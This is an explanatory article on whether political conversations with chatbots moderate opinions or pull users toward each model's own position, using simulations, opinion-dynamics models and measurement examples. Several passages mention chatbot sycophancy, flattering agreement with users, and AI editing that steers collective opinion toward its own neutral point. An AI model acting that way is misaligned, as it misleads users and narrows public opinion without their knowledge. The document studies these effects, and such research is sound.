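# How to tell whether chatbots moderate people's opinions or pull them toward the model's own views

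## Two explanations for milder opinions after talking to a chatbot

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about politics, and some studies find that people hold milder opinions after such a conversation. The conversation may have made them less extreme, whatever position the chatbot's answers express. Alternatively, it may have drawn them toward that position, so that people who began far apart end up closer to one another and to the chatbot. The difference matters because a few companies' chatbots serve hundreds of millions of users, and a common pull toward the same positions would narrow the range of opinion in a society.

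### The Financial Times analysis

Much of the recent argument goes back to John Burn-Murdoch's article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which the Financial Times published on 28 March 2026. Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and social beliefs to test how the most widely used chatbots shape conversations about politics and society. The answers came from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey, according to *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log.

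Every chatbot nudged users away from the extremes, though not all toward the same position. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, steered conversations toward the centre-right, which pushed most people to the right and hardline conservatives toward the centre. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered conversations toward the centre-left, which pushed most people slightly to the left and moderated the far left. Burn-Murdoch took the results as strong support for the theory that chatbots are "depolarising and technocratising", where "technocratising" means shifting influence toward experts.

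This analysis used simulated users, so it did not observe any person changing their mind. According to James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch set up copies of a language model as the users, told half of them what to believe based on the survey data, and had them all discuss political subjects with each chatbot. He then computed each user's "after" opinion as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%). On a scale from 0 to 10, a simulated user at 9 who receives a response at 4 ends at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.

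An average of two numbers always lies between them, so any user who differed from the chatbot's response had to move toward it. The size of the move was also an assumption, which Burn-Murdoch supported with a study of machine persuasion published in *Science* in December 2025. Rosen-Birch objects that the models in that study were instructed to persuade people, and that its results don't justify assuming a uniform 20% shift toward whatever a chatbot answers. The objection is sound, because an ordinary user who asks about rent control isn't talking to a program instructed to persuade them.

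The simulation could still measure where chatbots' responses fall when users with different views talk to them. That bears on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. If a chatbot echoed each user perfectly, the user at 9 would receive a response at 9 and stay there. Rosen-Birch objects that the analysis ignores sycophancy, but Burn-Murdoch reports that he allowed for it, and that the nudge away from the extremes persisted even when the chatbots knew a user's leanings. So the analysis is evidence about what chatbots write, at least to other language models, but it doesn't show whether people believe it afterwards.

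### Expert influence or a new groupthink

Those who welcome the result compare chatbots with earlier media. Burn-Murdoch groups TikTok with the printing press, because both let in radical and anti-establishment voices, and chatbots with radio and television, whose high barriers to entry favoured elites and experts. The philosopher Dan Williams had argued a few weeks earlier that social media moved power from experts to the masses and that language models move some of it back. Roper (2026) calls his essay excellent in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

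Matthews gives an example in *Pro-social media*. After an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed a woman in her car, users of the social network X asked Grok whether the video showed her trying to run him over. Grok answered that it did not, which annoyed many conservatives in the thread, and Matthews notes that rival models gave much the same answer. His explanation is that a social media feed selects different material for each person, while a chatbot with little information about its user behaves basically the same way for everyone. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds the commercial reason that developers' most important customers are businesses, and lawyers and bankers need accurate answers.

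There is some evidence from real people that chatbots inform them. In the AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, 2,858 people in the UK researched political issues such as immigration and vaccines, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, to almost exactly the same extent in both groups. This counts against the idea that chatbots are especially good at correcting people's beliefs.

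In *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, a column from September, the historian Stephen Mihm (2026) accepts that chatbots may reduce polarization but worries that the resulting consensus could be a new kind of groupthink. He recalls the 1950s and 1960s, when a handful of American networks gave most people much the same information and the CBS anchor Walter Cronkite closed his broadcasts with "And that's the way it is", as if no other version existed. Cable television fragmented this audience, as the number of national cable networks rose from 82 to 174 in the six years to 1998, and the internet fragmented it further. Mihm sees chatbots as "a digital Walter Cronkite". They produce the most likely answer given their training data, so they tend toward the middle and conventional wisdom and leave out minority views.

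Audience research from the mid-1960s supports the comparison. Matthews, who is on the hopeful side, cites a finding that 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three network newscasts. He also recalls that this consensus could exclude some views. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in Alabama. A few years later, Smith could have said the same things without trouble. Opinions outside the consensus can therefore include some that later become accepted, as well as those of cranks.

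Banjo (2026) gives a smaller modern example in *The revenge of Thomas Friedman*. She asked one of the most voracious readers she knows for the best business books he had read lately, and he sent her a list from the chatbot Claude that began with a bestseller from 2005.

Mihm's mechanism is less convincing than his history. If the most likely answer in the training data determined where a chatbot lands, Grok and GPT should land in the same place, since developers train their models on very similar text. But in Burn-Murdoch's simulation, they landed on opposite sides of the centre. Each company therefore partly chooses where "the middle" is, knowingly or not.

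Both camps expect opinions to converge, but they disagree about whether that is good. Convergence can simply mean that people have learned something when the question has a factual answer, such as whether a vaccine works. If people converge on how much immigration a country should allow, they may have adopted somebody else's values. The camps need to know how opinions changed before they can make progress on this disagreement.

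### The terms

The examples below use one issue, how far a government should restrict immigration.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion scale | The numbered scale that records a person's view of one issue | 0 means "not at all", 10 means "completely" |
| Extremity | How far an opinion lies from the midpoint of the scale | Opinions of 1 and 9 both have an extremity of 4 |
| Spread | How much people's opinions differ, measured by the standard deviation or its square, the variance | Opinions of 1, 3, 7 and 9 have a standard deviation of 3.2; opinions of 4, 5, 5 and 6 have one of 0.7 |
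| Group gap | The difference between the average opinions of two groups | Democrats average 2 and Republicans 8, a gap of 6 |
| Mean shift | The change in a population's average opinion | 1, 3, 7 and 9 become 0, 2, 6 and 8: the average falls from 5 to 4 and the spread stays the same |
| Variance collapse | A large fall in spread, wherever the average ends up | 1, 3, 7 and 9 become 4, 4, 5 and 5: the standard deviation falls from 3.2 to 0.5 |
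| Fixed point (ν) | The opinion that a conversation leaves unchanged on average, with people on either side moving toward it | People at 2 move to 2.4, people at 9 move to 8 and people at 4 stay, so ν = 4 |

"Depolarization" is ambiguous because writers use it for both a fall in extremity and a fall in the gap between groups. If all Democrats are at 2 and all Republicans at 8, and the Democrats then move to 8, the gap disappears but everyone is as extreme as before.

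The fixed point is also a different quantity from the model's position, which is where the model's own answers fall on the scale. Auditors can estimate the model's position by giving the model survey questions, while the fixed point is estimated from how people's opinions move. The two may not coincide, but if they do, that is a reason to think the model is drawing people toward its own position.

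### Why the two explanations look alike

Suppose two Democrats start at 1 and 3 on an opinion scale with a midpoint of 5, two Republicans start at 7 and 9, and a conversation moves each of them a fifth of the way toward some fixed point. That point is 5 if the conversation simply makes people less extreme, or the model's own position, such as 4 or 8, if it draws them toward the model.

| | Before | Fixed point 5 | Fixed point 4 | Fixed point 8 |
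|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Democrat | 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Second Democrat | 3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| First Republican | 7 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Second Republican | 9 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Average opinion | 5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Average extremity | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Group gap | 6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Extremity, spread and the group gap fall by the same amount in all three cases, though for extremity this holds only as long as nobody crosses the midpoint. A researcher who reported only these three measures would therefore conclude that a model at 8, which shares one party's outlook, had moderated everyone. This happens because a model anywhere inside the range of opinion has people on both sides of it, so those at both ends move inward as they approach it. Movement at the ends would reveal the model's pull only if the model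 were outside the range. A model at 10, for example, would move the Republican at 9 outward to 9.2.

The average differs between the two cases, and so does the effect on people near the centre. Someone who starts at 5 stays there if the conversation only moderates opinions, but moves to 5.6 and becomes more extreme if it pulls them toward a model at 8. Burn-Murdoch's result is similar. Hardliners on both flanks moved away from the extremes on average, while most simulated users drifted to the right with Grok and slightly to the left with the other three models. If the model is at 5, both explanations predict the same numbers, so a researcher has to test another model with a different position to see whether the point where opinions stay unchanged moves with it.

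### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Estimates of chatbot use depend heavily on what the survey asks. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. About half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily, but only 13% got news from them. In October, Pew asked 5,273 adults a narrower question and found that 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to a local news site's article, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Candidates' positions and fact-checking were among the most common purposes. British figures from the 2024 general election are higher. In an AI Security Institute survey of 2,499 adults, 32% of chatbot users, equal to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to look for information relevant to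 their vote.

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) found that 10% of people across the countries it covered used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, though Press Gazette reports no rise in the UK or the US. Only 1% called AI their main source of news, so chatbots are far less dominant than the networks were in 1965.

The small numbers matter more than they seem to, because people at the ends of the political scale, who have the furthest to move, are over-represented among those who use chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's data, 16% of very left-wing people and 15% of very right-wing people use them this way, which the institute attributes to their greater interest in news.

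Chatbot use is also concentrated in a few products. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Gemini, while roughly a tenth or fewer use Grok. If real users responded as the simulated ones did, the centre-left chatbots would have a larger total effect on opinion than the centre-right one. Six in ten adults also read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and a count of chatbot users can miss these readers.

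### What an investigator has to find out

The questions build on one another, so the order matters.

1. Did people's opinions change, and by more than the opinions of similar people who had no such conversation?
2. Did the population's average move, did its spread shrink, or both?
3. Where is the fixed point, and how strongly do people move toward it?
4. Where does the model itself stand on the issue, according to a measurement that uses no data on users' opinions?
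5. When people talk to a model with a different position, does the fixed point move with it?
6. Does the change last, and does it add up over many conversations?
7. How many people consult the same model or very similar ones, a state known as algorithmic monoculture, and what range of opinion would remain if they went on doing so?

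## How repeated pull toward one position changes a population

### One conversation

In the example of two Democrats at 1 and 3 and two Republicans at 7 and 9, a conversation moved everyone a fifth of the way toward a fixed point. If x is a person's opinion beforehand and ν is the fixed point, the general rule is

new opinion = b·x + (1 − b)·ν

The slope, b, is the share of the person's distance from the fixed point that remains afterwards, and the pull, 1 − b, is the share that disappears. In the example, the slope was 0.8 and the pull was 0.2.

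The rule can also cover some forms of sycophancy. Suppose a chatbot answers halfway between its usual position of 4 and the user's own opinion, and the user moves 20% of the way toward the answer. A user at 8 receives an answer at 6 and moves to 7.6, which is 10% of the way to 4. This kind of sycophancy halves the pull but leaves the fixed point at 4.

Averaging the rule over a whole population gives a new average of b·average + (1 − b)·ν, so

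change in the average = (1 − b)(ν − average)

In the example with a fixed point of 8, this is 0.2 × (8 − 5) = 0.6.

The spread depends on each person's distance from the average. Before the conversation, that distance is x − average. Afterwards it is (b·x + (1 − b)·ν) − (b·average + (1 − b)·ν), which simplifies to b(x − average) because the two terms in ν cancel. Everyone's distance from the average is therefore multiplied by b. The standard deviation and the group gap are also multiplied by b, and the variance is multiplied by b².

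This is why the spread fell from 3.2 to 2.5 whether the fixed point was 4, 5 or 8. We can calculate the strength of the pull from the loss of spread, but that formula doesn't include the fixed point, which affects only the change in the average.

### Many conversations

If people have n such conversations and nothing else changes their minds, their distance from the fixed point shrinks to bⁿ of its original size. With a 10% pull, ten conversations reduce the spread of opinions to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of what it was. If the fixed point is 8, opinions of 1, 3, 7 and 9 become 5.6, 6.3, 7.7 and 8.3.

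Average extremity is a misleading measure here. It falls from 3 to 1.7 over the first eight conversations, as the Democrats approach or cross the centre, then rises back to 3 as everyone gathers at 8. A study that stopped after eight conversations would report a large drop in polarization, even though the population would eventually become as extreme as before, with everyone on the same side.

### When people also influence one another

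People talk to each other too, and this can shrink the spread without any chatbot. In the model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including their own:

x(t + 1) = W·x(t)

Here x(t) is the list of opinions at step t. Each row of the matrix W holds the weights one person gives to everybody's opinions, and each row adds up to 1.

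Suppose each of the four people gives 80% of the weight to their own opinion and 20% to the group's average. Then 1, 3, 7 and 9 become 1.8, 3.4, 6.6 and 8.2, just as if each person had talked to a chatbot with a fixed point of 5. A fall in spread over time is therefore evidence of a chatbot's influence only if the spread falls less among similar people who don't use one.

If everyone's opinion reaches everyone else, directly or through other people, DeGroot averaging normally ends in complete agreement. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, call consensus the "one inevitable outcome" of such networks.

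The result is more drastic if everyone also hears a source that never changes its position, because everyone eventually agrees with that source. If each person gives the source a weight of 10% and other people the remaining 90%, each round cuts the greatest distance between anyone and the source by at least a tenth. This is because the average position of a person's contacts can't be further from the source than the most distant person in the population is. A weight of 1% would have the same result, but more slowly.

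*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports something similar in simulated populations of language models. Every model distorted opinions a little when it put them into words. Llama, for example, shifted them all downward, while Claude exaggerated the negative ones. When agents averaged one another's opinions, as in DeGroot's model, lopsided distortions built up until the agents confidently agreed on the wrong position. Agents that stayed attached to their original opinions ended up only slightly off.

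### Anchoring

A model in which any persistent source eventually converts everybody is hard to believe, since people disagreed about politics throughout the decades when three networks dominated American television. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended DeGroot's model to allow for lasting disagreement. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each person returns part of the way to their original opinion at every step:

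new opinion = λ·original opinion + (1 − λ)·weighted average of current opinions

The anchoring weight, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and DeGroot's model is the special case λ = 0. (Some authors use λ for the opposite quantity, a person's openness to influence, including Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) in *Opinion Dynamics*.) Friedkin and colleagues give fixed interests and circumstances as examples of what anchors a person's opinion. For instance, a farmer who employs migrant workers still has a reason to oppose immigration restrictions after each conversation about immigration.

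The same idea applies to repeated conversations with a chatbot:

new opinion = λ·original opinion + (1 − λ)·(b·current opinion + (1 − b)·ν)

Opinions stop changing when the new opinion equals the current one. At that point, the weight on the original opinion is λ/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − b)), and the rest is on ν. With a 10% pull (1 − b = 0.1) and an anchoring weight λ of 0.3, that weight is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.81, so the spread never falls below about 81% of its original size, however many conversations people have.

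The table compares the two cases for a population that starts with an average of 5 and talks to a chatbot with a fixed point of 8.

| Conversations | Spread left, no anchoring | Average, no anchoring | Spread left, anchoring 0.3 | Average, anchoring 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 90% | 5.3 | 93% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 81% | 5.6 | 89% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 59% | 6.2 | 83% | 5.5 |
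| 10 | 35% | 7.0 | 81% | 5.6 |
| Very many | 0% | 8.0 | 81% | 5.6 |

Two conversations without anchoring reduce the spread of opinions by 19%, the same as a very large number of conversations with anchoring. A researcher who measures opinions once and finds this reduction can't tell whether the process has just begun or is already over.

The floor depends heavily on the anchoring weight, λ. If λ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the spread can fall to 53%, and if λ is 0.01, it can fall to 9%. Doubling the pull to 20% has less effect, giving a floor of 68% when λ is 0.3.

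The outcome also depends on whether the anchor stays fixed. Friedkin and Johnsen equated it with a person's initial opinion because they assumed that past circumstances had formed it. Proskurnikov and Tempo drop this assumption in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) and let the anchor differ from the initial opinion. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes another variant, in which people have a series of discussions and start each one with the opinions they held at the end of the last.

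If the anchor moves in that way, the spread no longer has a floor. Each long series of conversations leaves 81% of the spread that was there before it, so 35% remains after five series. Whether years of chatbot use would cause a variance collapse therefore depends on whether people's anchors stay fixed for that long.

### A source that never updates

A conversation with one user doesn't ordinarily change the position a chatbot takes with others, at least until its developer trains a new version. In *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, Out, Tu and colleagues (2024) show how much this matters by comparing a source that keeps its opinion fixed with one that adjusts to its contacts like any other member of the network. They had newspapers and television in mind.

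A hypothetical population has 1,000 people with an average opinion of 5. Each person has the same number of contacts and gives a source at 6 as much weight as their own original opinion. If the source never updates, the predicted final average is 5.5. If the source does update, the average can't exceed 5.006, because the Friedkin–Johnsen process leaves the sum of all opinions unchanged in a network where influence between any two members is mutual. The source can therefore add at most its own opinion of 6 to the total, or 0.006 per person.

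Out and colleagues also studied repeated periods in which people's anchors reset to the opinions they have just reached. The source also moves, staying a fixed percentage above the current average. If it stays 20% above, the average in the example grows by 10% per period, and the source reaches the top of the scale after six periods. This models radicalization by a source that becomes more extreme as its audience does. A chatbot with a constant position would have a weaker effect, because its pull on the average fades as the average approaches that position.

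Researchers often treat a source as constant. *Macroscopic Noisy Bounded Confidence Models with Distributed Radical Opinions* (2019) gives the usual justification that outside signals change slowly compared with opinions. This is doubtful for chatbots, because companies replace their models every few months, and people's views on immigration, for example, may well change more slowly than that. If a company retrains its model on what users write, the model also becomes partly a source that changes in response to its users.

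### An AI system between people

Some people never ask a chatbot about politics but read posts that others have polished with one. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, model this case with a Friedkin–Johnsen network in which people respond to an altered version of their contacts' opinions. If a contact's opinion is x, they perceive b·x + (1 − b)·ν. This is the rule for a single conversation again, but it now acts on the message instead of the reader. (Tsirtsis and colleagues write m for the slope.)

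Each person's new opinion then has three parts:

new opinion = λ·original opinion + (1 − λ)·b·average opinion of contacts + (1 − λ)(1 − b)·ν

The first part is anchoring. The second is ordinary social influence, weakened by the factor b. The third pulls everyone toward ν, with a stronger pull on less stubborn people. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore compare the AI system to an "invisible neighbor" with a persistent opinion who influences everyone in the network. They call ν the AI system's neutral point because an opinion at ν passes through the system unchanged.

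They prove that opinions settle at a single equilibrium. If x* is the list of opinions that people would have reached without AI, the difference that AI makes is

shift = (1 − b)(I − bC)⁻¹(I − Λ)(ν·1 − W·x*)

W again holds the weights between people, Λ has their anchoring weights on its diagonal, C stands for (I − Λ)W, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a list of ones. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

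- The last bracket is the distance between ν and what each person would have heard from their contacts anyway. This gives the shift its direction.
- I − Λ makes the effect smaller for people with strong anchors.
- The inverse matrix equals I + bC + (bC)² + …, which adds the effects that arrive through contacts, contacts of contacts and so on.
- 1 − b scales everything by the strength of the pull.

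A simpler formula holds if everyone has the same anchoring weight and exerts as much influence in total as they receive:

shift in the average = (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − b)) × (1 − b)(ν − average)

The part after the multiplication sign, which Tsirtsis and colleagues call the one-off bias, is the change in the average from one unanchored conversation. The fraction before it is the amplification factor, which exceeds 1 whenever b(1 − λ) > λ. With a slope b of 0.9 and an anchoring weight λ of 0.3, the factor is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, so a one-off bias of 0.3 becomes a lasting shift of 0.57. At this slope, the factor falls below 1 once the anchoring weight exceeds about 0.47.

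The resulting average is 5.57, the same as in the table, where people talked only to a chatbot. In this special case, the network adds nothing to the shift in the average. The bias grows because people encounter it repeatedly.

An AI can shift people's opinions without affecting how far they spread. Suppose the four people at 1, 3, 7 and 9 all listen equally to the whole group. Without AI they settle at 3.8, 4.4, 5.6 and 6.2, and with AI at 4.4, 5.0, 6.2 and 6.8. The AI moves everyone 0.6 points to the right, but the spread falls to 30% of its original size in both cases because the people's influence on each other accounts for all of the loss.

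A large amplification factor doesn't imply a large shift either. With an anchoring weight of 0.1 and a fixed point three points from the average, a 1% pull has a factor of 8.3 and moves the average by 0.25, while a 10% pull has a factor of 4.7 and moves it by 1.4. Weak biases grow more in relative terms because they start small, and no bias can move the average past ν.

### The network simulations

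The formulas assume a straight-line relation between the original opinion and the altered one, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations with curved relations, which they estimated from posts edited by Google's open model Gemma 3. The main simulations used a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. Each user received an original opinion on one side or the other and an anchoring weight, and a fixed fraction of users had the model edit everything they posted. They ran each simulation for 100 steps and repeated it 20 times.

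On abortion, the AI's edits leaned toward "in favour", and a population that started out opposed became more favourable as more users adopted the AI. With 60% adoption, the shift in the long-run average opinion was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias. The shift grew as users became less stubborn, and it was largest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the model favoured the smaller one. Across topics, the long-run average tended to be higher where the edits were more biased toward "in favour". Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

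The average opinion always settled, but some individuals on Twitter and Google Plus kept changing their opinions, which cannot happen in the linear model. A nonlinear model can also have several fixed points, so different people's opinions can move toward different values.

These simulations are more realistic than most because they use a real network and real edits, but the people in them are simulated. Tsirtsis and colleagues chose the simulated people's original opinions and anchoring weights, and assumed that readers respond to an edited post as if it were the writer's own opinion. The figure of 8.9 is therefore the largest result under those choices, and Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of real users.

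### When people ignore distant views

In the models so far, people give weight to every opinion they hear. In bounded-confidence models, they ignore any opinion that differs from their own by more than a certain amount, called the confidence bound. The two standard versions are Deffuant's, in which people meet in pairs, and Hegselmann and Krause's, in which each person adopts the average of all opinions within the bound. Without an outside source, a wide bound produces consensus and a narrow one leaves separate clusters of opinion. In Deffuant's version, the shift between these outcomes occurs at a bound of about 27% of the opinion scale.

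*Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics* (Pineda and Buendía, 2014) added a media source at the top of the scale to both versions. The 1,000 simulated people started with opinions spread evenly across the scale. When people heard only the source, the share who adopted its opinion equalled the confidence bound as a fraction of the scale. With a bound of 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, for example, only the 30% of people above 7 are close enough to listen. A source at 5 would reach everyone between 2 and 8, twice as many. If people respond to chatbots this way, a moderate chatbot will change more minds than an extreme one.

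Pineda and Buendía also found that, for some bounds, a source won a majority less often when people heard it more often. Those near the source joined it so fast that the population split early, before local conversations could bring in the others. Sîrbu, Loreto and colleagues (2016), in *Opinion dynamics*, describe a similar result in a related model, where aggressive media campaigns may fail to reach the population.

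If the same four people have a bound of 4 and the chatbot's fixed point is 8, the Republicans at 7 and 9 both end up at 8, while the Democrats at 1 and 3 ignore the chatbot. The average, the average extremity and the group gap do not change, and the overall spread falls only from 3.2 to 3.1. Yet half the population now holds the chatbot's position, a change that is visible only in the spread within each party.

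In a bounded-confidence model, the spread of opinions can also depend on the source's position, unlike when everyone feels the same pull. In *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics*, Li, Su and colleagues (2023) added a language model with a fixed opinion to Hegselmann and Krause's version. Some simulated people ignored the language model, some listened to both it and their neighbours, and some relied on it completely. The final spread was smallest when the language model's opinion matched the population's initial average. This is probably because a source in the middle is close enough to influence people on both sides, while one at the edge pulls its listeners away from everyone else.

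When everyone relied on the model completely, they all adopted its opinion, but when everyone listened to both the model and their neighbours, opinions were 38.6% more diverse than without any language model. Whether a common source reduces the spread of opinions therefore depends on the assumptions, and it may not if people filter what they hear.

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* reports experiments in which participants gave their opinions on 20 or 31 issues on a scale from 0 to 100%. Neither a large disagreement with another person nor dislike of that person pushed participants' opinions further from that person's. This supports leaving backlash out of the models, but it doesn't settle whether people move toward a distant view or ignore it.

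### Other assumptions behind the predictions

The formulas for the average and the spread assume that everyone is pulled equally strongly. Suppose a chatbot's fixed point is 5, and Democrats move 20% of the way toward it while Republicans don't move. The four opinions become 1.8, 3.4, 7 and 9, and the average rises from 5 to 5.3. The average moves right even though the chatbot's fixed point is in the centre. A change in the average is therefore good evidence about the fixed point only if the groups are about equally responsive, or if the researcher estimates the pull separately for each group.

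When some people use a chatbot more than others, the spread of opinions can even increase. If only the two Republicans consult a chatbot whose fixed point is 10, the opinions eventually become 1, 3, 10 and 10, and the standard deviation rises from 3.2 to 4.1.

*Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2024) found large effects in both directions from changing how stubborn a few people were in Friedkin–Johnsen simulations. In a simulation on a Twitter network discussing the war in Ukraine, changing the stubbornness of 50 people could raise the average squared distance from the original average opinion by 208% or lower it by 51%, depending on whom the researchers chose and how. This distance equals the new variance plus the square of the mean shift, so it combines two quantities that an investigator needs to measure separately.

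The formulas leave out random influences such as news events and personal experience, which keep opinions from becoming identical. If these add a random change with a standard deviation of 0.5 between conversations, a 10% pull without anchoring brings the spread down to about 1.1 and no further. At that point, the random changes create disagreement as fast as the chatbot removes it. A stable spread therefore doesn't prove that people are anchored to their original opinions. To test for anchoring, a researcher has to follow the same people and check whether those who started on the right are still there.

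### Human evidence for the Friedkin–Johnsen model

The Friedkin–Johnsen model has more experimental support than its rivals. *Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) cites Friedkin and Bullo's statement that it is the only model of its kind tested in a consistent series of experiments on people. Friedkin co-created the model, so this claim isn't independent. Proskurnikov and Tempo's tutorial also describes the model as experimentally validated, but only for small and medium-sized groups.

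*Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions* describes such experiments. Groups of three or four undergraduates discussed a problem around a table and were told to try to reach agreement. Each student privately recorded an answer before and after the discussion, then divided 100 imaginary chips among the group's members to show how much each had influenced that student's final answer. The chips give a direct estimate of the weights, but people may misjudge who influenced them, and the instruction to seek agreement probably encouraged compromise.

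Friedkin and colleagues followed 30 small groups through 15 issues each, all about how confident one should be before choosing a risky option over a safer one. In their version of the model, the weight people give their own opinions is also their anchoring weight. This weight changed with experience, as people who had influenced the outcome of earlier issues became less open to influence and those who hadn't became more open. If the same happened with chatbots, users who often gave way would become less anchored, and the minimum spread of opinions would shrink over time.

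Chacoma and Zanette (2015) wrote in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence* that mathematical models of opinion formation largely lacked empirical grounds and were therefore little more than metaphors. Their experiment tested how 85 people changed their answers to 20 questions when influenced by others.

The experiments support the idea that people average other opinions with their own and remain partly attached to where they started. They don't show how large these effects are with chatbots, because the participants talked to other people and each discussion was short. An anchoring weight of 0.3 is only an illustration. It keeps 81% of the original spread of opinions, while a weight of 0.01 keeps 9%.

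## Measuring the shift in the average, the loss of spread and the point of convergence

Researchers can estimate the shift in the average, the loss of spread, the pull and the fixed point by recording each person's opinion before and after a conversation. No single number covers all four, and some common measures of polarization can make a model with a strong position look like the best moderator.

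The examples throughout use one hypothetical population, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 on the 0-to-10 immigration scale. Half of its members are Democrats, who average 2, and half are Republicans, who average 6. A conversation moves everyone a fifth of the way toward a fixed point, so the slope is 0.8. That point may be the midpoint of the scale (5), a model's position (7) or the population's own average (4), for instance if people mainly learn what everybody else thinks.

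| Measure | Formula | Before | Pull toward 5 | Pull toward 7 | Pull toward 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | x̄ | 4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Mean shift | x̄ after − x̄ before | – | +0.2 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | s = √(average of (x − x̄)²) | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | s after / s before | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean squared distance from the midpoint | average of (x − 5)² | 10 | 6.40 | 5.92 | 6.76 |
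| Group gap | Republican average − Democratic average | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Bimodality (kurtosis) | average of (x − x̄)⁴ / s⁴ − 3 | depends on shape | no change | no change | no change |
| Fixed point | a/(1 − b), from a regression | – | 5 | 7 | 4 |

### The average and the spread

A study has to report both the mean shift and the ratio of standard deviations. Only the mean shift depends on the fixed point, but the ratio is needed to show whether people disagree less. In the last column of the table, for example, the average stays at 4 even though the spread shrinks by a fifth.

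The average and the spread of opinion can change separately in real populations. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson examined American survey data from the 1970s to the 1990s in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (1996). Opinions about women's role in the family became more liberal and drew slightly closer together, with the variance on a 16-point scale falling from 6.28 in 1977 to 6.12 in 1994. On abortion, the variance rose from 5.19 to 5.96 without any large shift in the average. Across social issues overall, the study found little support for the popular belief that Americans had become sharply polarized. Evans repeated the analysis with newer surveys in *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?* and again found little evidence of general polarization.

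Simulations show even more clearly that opinions can lose much of their diversity while their average barely moves. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), Nasim and Fay had groups of 30 language-model agents read one another's posts and revise their opinions on eight claims, such as whether nuclear power is the safest source of electricity. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average shifted by between −0.15 and +0.15, depending on the claim. The variance fell by 29–45% on every claim, and the size of the fall was unrelated to the size or direction of the shift. All the agents ran on the same underlying model, so this is weak evidence about people.

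The ends of the scale can also make opinions look less spread out than they are. Suppose a conversation makes everyone four points more favourable to restrictions. People at 1, 3, 7 and 9 would move to 5, 7, 11 and 13, but the last two can only answer 10. The standard deviation of the answers falls from 3.2 to 2.1 even though the underlying disagreement has not changed. Researchers should therefore check how many people give the highest or lowest possible answer before attributing a smaller spread to convergence.

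### Distance from the midpoint

People who say that chatbots moderate opinion usually mean that users move toward the centre of the scale. The mean squared distance from the midpoint seems to capture this directly, but it mixes two quantities:

mean squared distance from the midpoint = variance + (average − midpoint)²

Before the conversation, the mean squared distance from the midpoint is 9 + 1² = 10, which is the variance plus the squared gap between the population's average and the midpoint. All three pulls reduce the variance to 5.76, so they differ only in the squared gap. That gap is 0.8² = 0.64 after the pull toward the midpoint, 0.4² = 0.16 after the pull toward the model at 7, and 1² = 1 after the pull toward the population's own average. The pull toward the model appears the most moderating because it moves people to the right, which offsets the population's lean to the left.

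A more extreme model would score even better on this measure, where lower is better. With a 20% pull, the score is lowest when the model's fixed point is 9, which brings the average to exactly 5. Even a model at 10, the end of the scale, scores 5.80, compared with 6.40 for a pull toward the midpoint. If the population's average were 6 instead of 4, the best-scoring position would be 1. A source can therefore score well by leaning against the majority, even if its own position is extreme.

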